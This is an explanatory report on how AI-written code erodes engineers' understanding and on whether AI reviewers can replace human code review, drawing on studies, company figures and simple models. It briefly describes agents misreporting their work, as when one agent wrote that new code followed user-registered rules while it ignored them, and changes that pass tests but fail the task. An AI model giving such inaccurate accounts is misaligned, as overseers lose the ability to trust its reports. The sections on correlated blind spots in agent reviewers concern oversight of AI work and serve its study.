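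Storey describes a student team that stalled in the eighth week of a course because simple changes kept breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but when she talked to them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. She calls the loss of a team's shared understanding *cognitive debt*, and the lack of a written record of goals, constraints and reasons *intent debt*. In March 2026 she defined cognitive debt as an erosion of understanding. By November she had widened this to "absence or erosion" in *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026). The wider definition suits agent-written code better, because the team may never have understood that code in the first place.

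The engineer Addy Osmani (2026), in *Comprehension Debt*, popularized another name for much the same problem. A web note, *Comprehension debt*, credits Jason Gorman with coining it in 2025. The definitions differ in whose understanding they count and what they compare it with:

| Term | Whose understanding | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive debt (Storey) | The team's | What it needs to change the system safely |
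| Cognitive debt (Tavantzis and colleagues) | A person's or a team's | What current or future work requires |
| Comprehension debt (Osmani) | Any human's | All the code that exists |

Osmani's definition of debt includes 50,000 lines that nobody has read, even if nobody will ever need to change them. The definition Tavantzis and colleagues use includes them only if the work requires somebody to understand them. This second kind of debt seems closer to what a team should worry about, but it is harder to measure because a team can't know in advance which code it will need to understand. Some researchers also use "cognitive debt" to mean reduced mental engagement in people who write with AI, which is closer to skill loss.

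### A simple account of the stock

Understanding debt is the backlog of merged code that nobody understands. Each week it grows by the amount of such code merged and shrinks by the amount people learn or delete.

Suppose a team merges 10,000 lines of code a week and somebody understands 80 percent of them. The other 2,000 lines add to the team's debt. If output triples to 30,000 lines and the understood share falls to 50 percent, the team adds 15,000 lines of debt a week, or 7.5 times as many. Tripling the output alone would have raised the weekly addition to 6,000 lines. The other 9,000 come from the rise in the share nobody understands, from 20 to 50 percent.

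How the debt grows from here depends on how the team reduces it. If engineers have time to learn 2,000 lines of old code a week, the debt was stable before the change and now grows by 13,000 lines a week. If the team instead learns or deletes 2 percent of the backlog each week, the debt eventually levels off at 750,000 lines, compared with 100,000 before the change. A fixed number of lines per week seems more realistic for learning, which takes human time. Deletion is easier to scale up because an agent can replace a module in an afternoon, although somebody then has to understand the replacement.

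Debt also grows when people forget code they used to understand. If a team knows 500,000 lines and forgets half a percent of them each week, it adds 2,500 lines of debt a week, more than it originally added through new code. Regularly working on a program refreshes engineers' memory of it, so those who hand that work to agents may forget faster. None of the experiments below lasted long enough to test this.

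Lines of code are a poor unit for measuring this debt. One line that determines which invoice date the company uses may matter more than a thousand lines of translated button labels. Agents may also write more lines for the same job, which would increase the measured debt even if everyone understood the system as well as before. People can understand a line partly, or know what it does but not why it is there. Two engineers may each understand half of a system while neither knows how the halves affect each other.

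A better unit might be wrong answers to questions about the system. A team could list 50 plausible changes, ask its engineers what each would affect, and count the wrong answers. This is based on one of Storey's warning signs, in which someone makes a change and gets an unexpected result.

### Learning a new library with AI help

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the best-known experiment on AI help and learning, a randomized trial at Anthropic. The 52 participants, mostly professional or freelance programmers, had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of them had used Trio before. Half had a chat assistant that could see their code and write complete solutions, while the other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

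Anthropic's summary gives average scores of 50 percent with the assistant and 67 percent without it. The paper reports a statistically significant difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

The largest gap in quiz scores was on debugging questions. People without the assistant ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those who had it. Shen and Tamkin think resolving errors taught participants how the library works. People who retyped generated code did about as well on the quiz as those who pasted it, so handling the code for longer didn't seem to help.

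How people used the assistant mattered more. Four people who had it write all the code finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39 percent. Two who had it write the code and then asked follow-up questions about it took 24 minutes and scored 86 percent. These groups are tiny. People also chose their own approach, so the two who asked questions may have been more interested in learning to begin with.

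The trial measured what people learned about a library rather than how well they knew their own program, so it is evidence about skill and only indirect evidence about understanding debt. But a lack of skill can turn into understanding debt later, because an engineer who never learned how Trio handles errors will have trouble judging any agent's code that uses it.

### Understanding one's own generated code

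*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 computer science students on code they had just submitted. The students built a web version of a tic-tac-toe variant. Some worked with a coding agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered up to 12 questions about their own programs, such as which functions the code contained and what would happen if a certain line changed.

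Agent users built more accurate programs in less time than chatbot users but understood them much less well. They scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on understanding, so if scores follow a bell curve, the average agent user scored below nearly four fifths of chatbot users.

The students also had to add features without the agent. Those who had used it earlier did slightly better, but only because they started from better programs. After the researchers adjusted for that, they did worse than the other students.

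The six students who let the agent's edits through automatically by sending another prompt averaged 62 percent on the questions, and the seven who accepted edits file by file averaged 78 percent. The second group's stronger background in web programming probably explains part of that gap, but even that group scored below the average for chatbot users. Clicking "accept" on each file doesn't prove that a student read it, but the result suggests that reviewing an agent's code builds less understanding than writing code does.

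In a smaller comparison, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, had 35 students, academics and developers each write one short Java method by hand and another with a chat assistant. For a third method, they only read the task description. The researchers then planted faults in all three methods and asked participants to find them:

| Code | Faults found | Average time spent searching |
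|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with the assistant | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

People who prompted the assistant and checked its work only partly understood the code, but their understanding was closer to an author's than to a stranger's. People who wrote code by hand had an advantage partly because they remembered it. Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59 percent of the faults they found in handwritten methods, compared with 34 percent in methods written with the assistant.

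In this experiment, taking on the debt saved time overall. The assistant saved about ten minutes of programming per task and added only 30 seconds to the search for faults. People did miss more faults, though, and in a payment system the harm from those could far outweigh the time saved. One participant said of generated code that passed its tests, "That's a problem for my future self." The experiment didn't measure that later work. Each task involved a single method, and participants searched for faults in the same session, before they had much time to forget the code.

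Engineers with several background agents probably understand less than the people in this experiment did, because they don't watch the code being written. Some of the ParallelPilot testers felt less familiar with their agents' work after just 20 minutes. However, Oertel and colleagues cite a study of 21 people by Alakmeh and colleagues that found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI, although participants who let AI steer them struggled to explain or transfer what they had done.

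### When another developer takes over the code

If AI-assisted code were itself harder to understand, newcomers should find it harder to change. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested this with 151 people, 95 percent of them professional developers. In the first phase, 76 people added a feature to a Java web application, about half of them with AI tools. In the second, 75 new developers each extended one of the resulting programs, assigned at random, without AI.

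Developers who inherited AI-assisted code took about as long to extend it as those who inherited handwritten code, and the quality of their additions didn't differ significantly. The researchers measured quality by test coverage and by CodeHealth, a score that falls as a program accumulates structural problems.

The experiment could easily have missed a small penalty. It had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation, but only a 17 percent chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. It also took place in late 2024, and nobody in the first phase handed the whole task to an autonomous agent.

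This result is compatible with the experiments on people's own code, because Borg and colleagues compared two groups of developers who had never seen the program before. Neither group could have had an author's understanding of it. The experiment showed no sign that AI tools added technical debt by leaving worse code behind. It couldn't show whether the original developers who used AI understood their own programs less well, because the researchers never asked them to change those programs again.

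A company loses that knowledge only if the author would otherwise have stayed. If developers leave every few months, newcomers maintain most of the code anyway, so the authors' understanding matters less.

### Can an agent explain the code on demand?

Phoenix (2026), in *Comprehension Debt Is Refinanceable*, agrees with Osmani that AI widens the gap but argues that we should make understanding easy to regenerate. In his words, "Debt you can refinance at zero percent is not really debt." An engineer who needs to know how the invoice list works can ask an agent and get an answer in a minute. If the code is a mess, the agent can rewrite it.

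Naur's work doesn't settle the matter against Phoenix. *Programming as Theory Building*, a summary of his essay of the same name, explains why he thought documentation can't contain a theory. Programmers have to recognize when a new requirement resembles something the program already handles, and Naur held that such resemblances, like those between faces, can't be reduced to written criteria. But software now recognizes faces without written criteria. An agent that can modify a program sensibly, explain it and answer questions about it would seem to have much of what Ryle meant by a theory. So the better test is whether people can do their part of the work without understanding the system beforehand.

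Suppose the billing system fails at night and the agent is unavailable. The engineer must then read unfamiliar code under pressure. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, participants took twice as long on methods they hadn't seen before as on their own, and missed nearly three times as many faults. If she had a second agent from another company, she could use that instead. She may also be able to restore yesterday's version without understanding the code, unless the fault has been there for months or has already corrupted the data.

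It is worse if the agent is available but wrong. The engineer can test some of its explanations, for example by applying its fix to a copy of the system, but she first needs to know enough to doubt them. Storey cites research by Shaw and Nave in which people who adopted AI output with little scrutiny grew more confident even when the output was wrong.

Whether to prepare for that night depends partly on what an outage costs. Suppose keeping up with a module takes 50 hours a year, the module has a one-in-five chance of a serious outage each year, and an engineer who knows it would end the outage two hours sooner. Keeping up then saves an average of 0.4 hours of outage a year, so it is worth the time only if an hour of outage costs more than 125 hours of an engineer's time. That could easily be true of a payment system, but not of an internal tool. For much of a company's code, Phoenix is probably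 right that learning it in advance is a waste.

Explanations help less with decisions about what the system should do. An agent can report that the list is sorted by issue date and name every screen that would change if it were sorted by due date, but it can't find out which order the company wants if nobody wrote that down. Storey warns that people sometimes can't recover the reasons for a decision later, whereas they can clean up messy code at any time. The person who decides needs to know how customers use the list and what else the company promised them, but not how the sorting code works. Phoenix's argument therefore seems stronger for code than for decisions about its purpose.

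When the engineer reviews the next change, she can ask an agent to explain the change and the code around it. This could make up for much of what she doesn't know, but only where she thinks to ask. If she has forgotten that invoices have two dates, she won't ask whether the change mixes them up. She could ask what to worry about, and a good agent might mention the dates, but she would then be relying on the agent to choose which problems she considers.

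An explanation also takes time to absorb. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the two people who asked follow-up questions about generated code took 23 percent longer than those who delegated everything. Two people are too few for a reliable estimate, but the extra time was more than the zero percent in Phoenix's argument. If the engineer skips the explanation, she still has the debt, even though she could have cleared it at any time.

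### How the debt could feed on itself

Understanding debt can slow later reviews, which can add to the debt. A reviewer who doesn't know the surrounding code needs longer for each change. If she has no extra time, she either reviews fewer changes or reads each one less closely, and either way she learns less about the code that the next change will build on.

A small model shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose an engineer has eight hours a week to review 50 changes. She needs ten minutes to understand a change to code she knows and 20 minutes if she doesn't know the code, and she approves without review any changes she has no time for. If she knows 80 percent of the code, the average change takes her 12 minutes. She can then review 40 of the 50 changes, or 80 percent, so the share of the code she knows stays the same.

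Now the number of changes doubles to 100. At 12 minutes each, she would still understand 40 of them. But as unread changes replace the code she knew, the average review gets slower. Her knowledge eventually settles at about 28 percent of the code. At that point each review takes just over 17 minutes, and she understands 28 of the 100 changes.

In this model, the feedback makes the loss worse but doesn't cause total collapse. The outcome depends heavily on the assumption that unfamiliar code takes twice as long. If it took no longer, there would be no feedback. The model also leaves out explanations from agents that would shorten the 20 minutes.

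Several findings support individual links in this loop. Most programmers in the Microsoft survey said unfamiliar files took longer to review. In Balepur and colleagues' study, students who understood their programs better also extended them more successfully, even after adjusting for the programs' initial quality. Practitioners in Tavantzis and colleagues' sources link the debt to shallower reviews, though the researchers don't report how many do.

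None of these studies followed the whole loop. Oertel and colleagues leave open whether the debt accumulates over time and across tasks, and how it accrues interest. Storey argues that cognitive, technical and intent debt reinforce one another, but she presents this as a model and doesn't estimate how strong the effects are.

Researchers could measure the loop by quizzing a team every month on randomly chosen parts of its system, and recording how long its reviews take and how many planted defects the team catches. Slower reviews after a drop in quiz scores would be consistent with the loop, but a busy month could cause both. A stronger test would randomly choose some modules in which engineers must study every change, and leave review of the others as it is. If the loop is real, engineers should later review changes to the studied modules faster than changes to the others, or catch more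 defects in them, and the difference should grow each month.

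## Letting agents review other agents' code

An engineer who can't read all her agents' changes can have other agents review them. An AI reviewer doesn't tire, and it can look up code that she has forgotten or never knew. How much of her work it can take over depends on which defects it finds and how much it gives her to read.

### How Cloudflare's reviewer works

*Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the system that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, built for its own engineers. Cloudflare first tried giving a language model the diff and asking it to find bugs. The model returned vague suggestions, reports of syntax errors that didn't exist, and advice to add error handling to functions that already had it.

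The current system starts when an engineer opens a merge request, GitLab's name for a pull request. Software removes files it treats as noise, such as compressed code, and then sets the number of agents for the change. A change of up to ten lines normally gets one general reviewer and a coordinator. Larger changes get more reviewers, and any change to a security-related file gets the full set of up to seven specialists. They cover security, performance, code quality, documentation, releases, the company's engineering rules, and the instruction files coding agents rely on.

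Each specialist agent receives the changed lines, the engineer's description, earlier comments and any previous findings. It can open other files and search the repository. Its instructions list what to look for and what to ignore. For example, the security reviewer must leave out theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. Cloudflare found these exclusions especially valuable, because developers would otherwise get so many speculative warnings that they would learn to ignore them all.

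The specialists label each finding as critical, a warning or a suggestion. The coordinator, which usually runs on a more capable model, merges duplicates and drops nitpicks and false alarms. If it isn't sure about a finding, it reads the source code to check. It then decides what happens to the merge request:

| Findings that remain | Decision |
|---|---|
| None, or only trivial suggestions | Approve |
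| Suggestions, or some warnings without risk to live systems | Approve with comments |
| Several warnings that suggest a pattern of risk | Withdraw any earlier approval |
| Anything critical, or a risk to live systems | Block the merge |

The engineer gets a structured comment with the remaining findings. She can fix a problem or reply that she won't, which closes the finding. If she disagrees, the coordinator considers her reasons in the next review. A human reviewer can override the system by commenting "break glass."

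In the month to 9 April 2026, Cloudflare's system ran 131,246 reviews on 48,095 merge requests. The median review took 3 minutes 39 seconds, and the average one cost $1.19. There were about 1.2 findings per review, or 3.3 per merge request, though an unfixed finding counts again in the next review. Of the findings that Cloudflare breaks down by specialist, 55 percent were suggestions and 5 percent were critical.

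Cloudflare says the system flags real bugs "with impressive accuracy," but it doesn't report what share of the findings were right or how many defects the system missed. The result Cloudflare emphasizes most is that engineers overrode the system on only 0.6 percent of merge requests. But engineers only need an override when the system blocks a merge request, so the share of blocked requests they overrode would be more informative. Cloudflare doesn't report how many were blocked.

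GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* describes other measures: tests on known code issues, thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, and whether developers resolve flagged issues before merging. The last two show whether developers find the comments useful, but they don't capture defects the reviewer missed.

Review agents can also make their findings easier to check by citing evidence, such as related code or a passage of documentation. Strategize Your Career's *AI Wrote More Code. Who Reviews It?* describes an engineer who requires this for every finding. One agent found that a program left out fields required by JSON-RPC, a standard for messages between programs. The engineer had reviewed the code but hadn't read enough of the standard to notice. Because the agent cited the relevant section, the engineer could confirm the finding with a quick read.

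### The case for ending mandatory human review

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that companies should stop requiring people to review most changes. He presents no new experiment, but builds on earlier research. His argument has three premises:

1. Agents can serve every purpose of review faster and at lower cost than people.
2. Requiring people to review agents' code is a dead end. The code looks right and the tests pass, so people approve it without real scrutiny, and the queue grows as agents write more.
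3. Human review costs as much as ever, but its benefit shrinks as agents leave fewer defects for people to find. For routine changes, Monperrus thinks the cost already exceeds the benefit.

He concludes that an independent agent should review agents' code, and that its approval should be enough for most features, bug fixes and routine updates. People would still decide on high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code that a named person must be legally accountable for. They would also handle changes that depend on requirements no agent has access to, and step in when a reviewing agent reports that it is uncertain.

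Much of the evidence on queues and silent approvals supports the second premise. But a company could also respond by sending people fewer changes and giving them time to read them properly. So the argument depends mostly on the first premise, for which Monperrus has less evidence. He lists team awareness among the purposes of review but never explains how agents would provide it.

To show how capable agents are, he cites SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems of which the best agents solved more than 70 percent by late 2025. That figure comes from a leaderboard that mainly used a subset called SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) warned that this subset was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen the problems or their solutions during training. The benchmark also tests whether agents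 can write a fix, not whether they can find faults in someone else's. The main studies he cites on review itself date from 2022 and 2023, so they provide little evidence about current agents, which may be much better.

His exception for missing requirements may also cover more changes than it seems to. Sorting the invoice list looks routine, but the correct order depends on which date the billing team uses. If nobody wrote that down, a person should review the change. A reviewing agent without that information has no reason to report uncertainty, so it would probably treat the change as routine.

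### Why a merge rate doesn't measure accuracy

Some vendors also suggest that agents can handle most review. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, cite a report by Qodo, which sells AI review, claiming that 80 percent of pull requests get no human comments when AI review is on. To test how well agents do alone, the researchers took agents' pull requests from AIDev that had review comments but no formal approval or request for changes:

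| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only review agents | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
| Only people | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

When both commented, projects merged between 61 and 68 percent. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that review agents can't effectively replace people.

The merge rates alone don't support that conclusion, because a better reviewer can produce a lower merge rate. If 40 of 100 pull requests are defective, a perfect reviewer lets 60 merge, while a reviewer that never finds anything lets all 100 merge. To compare the reviewers' accuracy, researchers would have to know which changes were defective.

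The review agents in this sample also gave no formal verdicts. People may have commented on the pull requests they wanted and left the rest to the bots, and the rest would then have been merged less often however good the bots were. Still, a pull request with comments only from bots is less likely to be merged, which is a reason not to treat such comments as a finished review.

Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that noisy comments contributed to the low merge rate. They used keywords and manual checks to identify comments about serious matters such as crashes, security or architecture. In 60 percent of the 98 pull requests that closed unmerged, these made up no more than 30 percent of the comments. But they didn't analyze merged pull requests this way, and those may have had just as much noise. The results also aren't limited to general-purpose reviewers, since GitHub's security scanner commented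 on 36 of the 98.

### Comments that developers reject

Developers' replies are more direct evidence about individual comments. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, examined comments by CodeRabbit, a widely used AI reviewer, in 239 GitHub repositories from September 2023 to September 2025. Developers accepted 36.4 percent of the comments they replied to, and rejected 56.3 percent. The study also classified the reasons for rejection, which are given here as shares of all 31,073 comments with a reply:

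| Developer's response | Share |
|---|---|
| Accepted the suggestion | 36.4% |
| Discussed it with a colleague | 7.3% |
| Rejected it because the problem didn't exist | 24.4% |
| Rejected it because the weakness was deliberate | 13.3% |
| Rejected it as a matter of preference | 10.3% |
| Rejected it as outside the purpose of the change | 5.7% |
| Rejected it because someone had already dealt with it | 2.6% |

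Fewer than half of the rejected comments were false alarms. In one case, CodeRabbit correctly reported that a function had no error handling, but the developer had left it out on purpose because the program was a prototype. Developers can also be wrong to reject a comment.

The 56.3 percent figure may not apply to all of CodeRabbit's comments, because developers replied to only 9 percent of the 332,693 comments, and those who disagreed may have had more reason to reply. Explicit rejections make up only 5 percent of all comments, but we don't know what developers thought of the ones they left unanswered. They may have fixed some problems without replying and ignored other comments. Lin and colleagues also had a language model classify most replies and told it to count a reply as a rejection unless the developer agreed or consulted a colleague, so an ambiguous reply could count as a rejection.

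The accepted share rose by about half a percentage point a month, and the data are a year old, so current review agents may do better. About 43 percent of CodeRabbit's comments concerned functional defects, compared with 14 percent of comments by human reviewers at Microsoft before coding agents. However, developers rejected more than a third of CodeRabbit's comments on functionality as wrong, redundant or out of scope, compared with a quarter of those on maintainability.

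### Giving the reviewer the agent's work history

Developers' replies can't show which defects an AI reviewer missed. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured missed defects in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, using 339 changes that three coding models wrote for 113 programming tasks. A language model compared each change with the task's reference solution and listed what a reviewer should object to, producing 882 reference comments. On 100 pull requests written by people, a similar procedure recovered 81 percent of the concerns that human reviewers had raised.

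The researchers then had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, review the changes using two different review tools. In some reviews, it also had the coding agent's work history, a record of the agent's messages, commands and test results. These are the average shares of the reference comments that it found:

| What the reviewer used | Reference comments found |
|---|---|
| The diff and repository | 23.0% |
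| The same, plus the full work history | 25.9% |
| The same, plus only the messages | 29.0% |
| The same, plus a list of questions drawn from the history | 30.4% |

The history can reveal assumptions that the diff doesn't. In one task, an agent added a feature to a library that converts data into typed objects. The library lets developers register their own conversion rules, and the agent wrote that its new code would still follow them. The reviewer tested this with a rule that always returned 999, but the new code ignored the rule and returned 1.

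Reviewers given the full history opened only about a tenth of it, which may explain why the shorter versions helped more. The question list worked best on average, but it raised the median cost of a review from $0.36–$0.56 to $1.13–$2.06.

Part of the gain may come from knowing what the engineer wanted, because the work history included the original request, while the reviewers who had only the diff and repository got no task description. Luo and colleagues also didn't measure how many of the reviewers' comments were wrong, so it isn't clear whether the extra findings came with more false alarms.

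A reference solution is only one way to do a task, so some of the missed comments may not describe real defects. But 51 of the comments explained why a change had failed the task's tests. The reviewer found 23 percent of these without the history and 40 percent with the question list, which was the best method.

### Shared blind spots

GPT-5.6 Sol found a smaller share of the reference comments in its own code than in the other two models' code (16 to 17 percent versus 24 to 28 percent without the history). This could be because a model misses the same things when reviewing as when writing. But its code had about half as many reference comments as the others', so the remaining faults may have been harder to find. Having each model review both its own code and the others' would help separate these explanations.

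Shared blind spots can greatly reduce the value of a second check. Suppose the checks that a coding agent runs on its own work miss 20 percent of defects, and so does the reviewer. If their errors are independent, both miss 20 percent of 20 percent, or 4 percent. In general, if each misses a share p and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p at 0.2, this is 0.04 + 0.16ρ. For every 100 defects, 20 get past the author's checks, and the reviewer's success with those 20 depends on the correlation:

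| Correlation | Caught by the reviewer, of 20 | Missed by both, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 12 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 |

At a correlation of 0.5, a reviewer that catches 80 percent of all defects catches only 40 percent of those that reach it. A company that tests its reviewer on a random set of defects would therefore overestimate how much the reviewer adds.

Adding more reviewers of the same kind may not help much. A correlation of 0.5 would arise if the checks all succeeded or all failed together on half of all defects and were independent on the other half. If each check missed 20 percent of the defects in each half, 12 of every 100 defects would get past two checks, and at least 10 would get past any number of them. Adding a person who missed half of all defects, but independently of the agents, would cut the 12 to 6, which is a larger improvement than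 any number of additional agents could make.

In *Agents Write My Code. Agents Review It. I Referee*, Danjou has several agents look for problems in each change from different angles. He accepts that they share blind spots because they share a base model, and he also relies on automated checks he has read himself and on his own final review. Monperrus suggests combining reviewers based on different models. This should help if the models fail in different ways, but none of them will have access to a billing rule that nobody wrote down.

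People's errors aren't fully independent of agents' errors either, because a subtle defect can be hard for both to see. The strength of Monperrus's third premise therefore depends on how many of the agents' remaining defects a person would catch. A good agent could leave few defects, but a person from the billing team would notice most of them at once.

### Passing tests as a substitute for reading

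Tests don't have a language model's blind spots unless a model writes them, so an engineer might merge any change that passes them. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, examines how well this would work. METR had four maintainers of three open-source Python projects review 296 agent-written changes, most of which had passed SWE-bench's tests. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each change. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (both 2025).

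The maintainers would have merged about a third to a half of the agents' changes that passed the tests. They accepted 68 percent of a set of human-written changes that the projects had actually merged, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 68 percent to adjust for the maintainers' strictness. After this adjustment, about half of the agents' test-passing changes still would not have been merged.

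Some of the rejected changes broke unrelated code or didn't fix the original problem, but others were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions, so the result doesn't mean that half were defective. The news site The Decoder emphasizes that many of the rejections were for functional errors. The changes with these errors had passed tests written for the specific problem.

The agents could not revise their work after feedback, and doing so would probably have made more of it acceptable. The maintainers also lacked their usual automated checks, and the study includes no model from 2026.

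Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* notes that tests written for a particular change may accept only one way of making it. But when maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests in METR's sample, they found wrongly rejected code for only one of 27 problems.

### Whether people have less to read

Automated review saves an engineer time only if it lets her read less. Suppose a change takes ten minutes to read, and the AI reviewer leaves three comments that take two minutes each to judge. If she reads the whole change and the comments, her review takes 16 minutes, though she may catch more defects. If she reads only the comments, her review takes six minutes, but she relies on the AI reviewer to have flagged every defect.

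The coding agent could instead address the comments before she sees the change, so she would spend ten minutes reading a better version. But an agent that follows every comment will also act on the false alarms, for example by adding error handling to a prototype whose author left it out on purpose.

The time people spend per useful comment varies greatly between tools. Chowdhury and colleagues cite an analysis in which developers addressed 60 percent of human reviewers' comments, but only 0.9 to 19.2 percent of comments from each AI tool. If people spend two minutes on each comment, each addressed comment takes about ten minutes with the best tool and 3.7 hours with the worst. Cloudflare reduces this time by limiting what its AI reviewers flag, but a reviewer that reports less will probably also miss more.

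There is little evidence so far that agents improve review overall. Luo and colleagues cite a study by Zhong and colleagues of 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 projects. Projects that used agents in review sometimes reached decisions faster, but their reviews were no better. At the company with the doubling mandate, AI review spread to most pull requests, yet the median reviewer wrote as many comments as before.

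### What agents' reviews leave out

When an agent reviews a change, no second person learns how the code works. Monperrus suggests that agents can write explanations for the team whenever a change merges. He admits that engineers would share less knowledge through informal conversation, and recommends pair programming and mentoring instead. Both take some of the time that automated review is supposed to save.

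An agent also can't be held accountable for a change it approves. Monperrus would keep a named person accountable for regulated code, but after a failure in a routine change, a company could find that no person had decided to accept the code or could explain it.

Agents may also lack the context to judge whether a change is a good idea. Cloudflare says its AI review system doesn't replace human review, "at least not yet," partly because the agents lack information about why engineers designed the software the way they did. The agents can detect that a change alters how programs communicate, but can't confirm that every affected program has been updated.

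Danjou hasn't read a full diff line by line in weeks, but he still checks whether each change fits his company's unwritten knowledge, such as why an earlier version of a feature drove a customer away. He settles disputes only where a colleague has left a comment, because he takes that as a sign that such knowledge matters. If his colleagues also stop reading changes, he will lose that signal.

Teams can write some of this knowledge down. When someone in billing notices that a list uses the wrong date, she can add a rule to the reviewer's instructions or, more reliably, write an automated test. A person still has to notice the mistake the first time, but it is then unlikely to need human attention again.

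## How AI companies review code written by their own agents

Companies that build coding agents also use them heavily, so they were among the first to find that agents write code faster than people can read it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have published figures on how much of their own work AI now does, but none of these figures measures how much code ships without anyone reading it.

### Written by AI, led by AI and read by nobody

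Of three measures of AI's role in coding, only the share of merged lines that no person read before merging describes human review. The share of code written by AI includes every line an AI system produced, regardless of who read it afterward. The share of work led by AI is the share of tasks in which the AI does most of the job from a short instruction.

The share of code that AI writes, the share of work it leads, and the share of code that no one reads can differ widely. Suppose an engineer tells an agent step by step how to sort the invoice list, then reads every line of the result. AI wrote all of the code but led none of the work, and no code went unread. If she instead types a one-sentence request and merges the result unread, all three shares are 100 percent.

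Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the lines of code that Anthropic merged into production in May 2026, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic's leaders have also estimated 90 percent or more, a figure that includes scripts and experimental code. The lower figure is cautious because the attribution system misses some of Claude's lines, and the remaining lines include code that other software generated automatically. The higher figure includes more of the code that least needs human review, such as scripts that someone runs once and deletes.

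Neither figure puts a tight limit on the share of code that went unread. Anthropic's engineers have at least seen the lines they typed themselves, but they could have read all of Claude's lines or none of them.

The figure for work led by AI comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. The company rated its AI research and development on a scale devised by the nonprofit Epoch AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, or "leads," it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

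| Measure at Anthropic | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Merged production code written by Claude | over 80% | May 2026 |
| AI R&D that Claude led (AL4) | 26% | August 2026 |
| AI R&D in which Claude collaborated or led (AL3 or AL4) | over 90% | August 2026 |
| Merged code that no person had read | not given | |

The 26 percent is part of the 90 percent, so Claude was still working under close direction in roughly two thirds of the R&D. In February, it had led less than 1 percent. The headline of Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, makes Claude sound more independent than it was, since AL4 requires a human supervisor. But AL4 doesn't require the supervisor to read the code, so someone could supervise an experiment by checking only its results.

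### Eight times as much code per engineer

The number of lines of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024, rose in 2025, and then rose faster. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

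If Claude wrote 80 percent of that code, the other 20 percent would still be 1.6 times an engineer's total output in 2024. People who now mostly direct agents are unlikely to be typing more than they used to, so the remainder probably includes a good deal of generated code and some of Claude's own work that the company failed to attribute.

Lines of code are a reasonable starting point for estimating review load because somebody has to read them, though they are a poor measure of value. Anthropic doesn't publish its engineers' review hours. If its engineers had started from the 2.6 hours a week that Google's engineers used to spend on review, and still read at the same speed, eight times as much code would take 20.8 hours a week. The engineer who started the agent would also have to read the change. If that took as long as a colleague's review, the two readings would take 41.6 hours a week.

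Something has to give, and Anthropic reports that human code review "has become a new bottleneck." It presents this as an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a share p of a job becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

times as fast. Suppose writing takes 60 percent of the work on a change and review takes 40 percent. Making the writing eight times as fast makes the whole job 2.1 times as fast, and even instant writing would only make it 2.5 times as fast. The rest of the gain has to come from faster review or less of it.

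At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed code changes for bugs, security flaws and other defects before they merge. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier claude.ai incidents if it had reviewed every change. That is a strong result in one respect, because all of those bugs had got past the company's checks at the time. But the reviewer would have missed the rest, and Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms it would have raised.

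The result may also not apply to the code Anthropic merges today. The company describes the bugs as mistakes its engineers missed in code they wrote. Claude could be worse at catching mistakes in its own code, because it may have the same blind spots when reviewing as when writing. A test on bugs from 2026, grouped by whether an engineer or Claude wrote the code, would be more informative.

Anthropic describes its engineers as "directing and reviewing" Claude's code. It doesn't say how many changes merge after automated review alone, or how closely people read the others.

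It does offer evidence that the code is getting better. Staff correct Claude, redirect it or take over from it less often than they did a year ago. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged each session, counting it as successful if the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without needing corrections.

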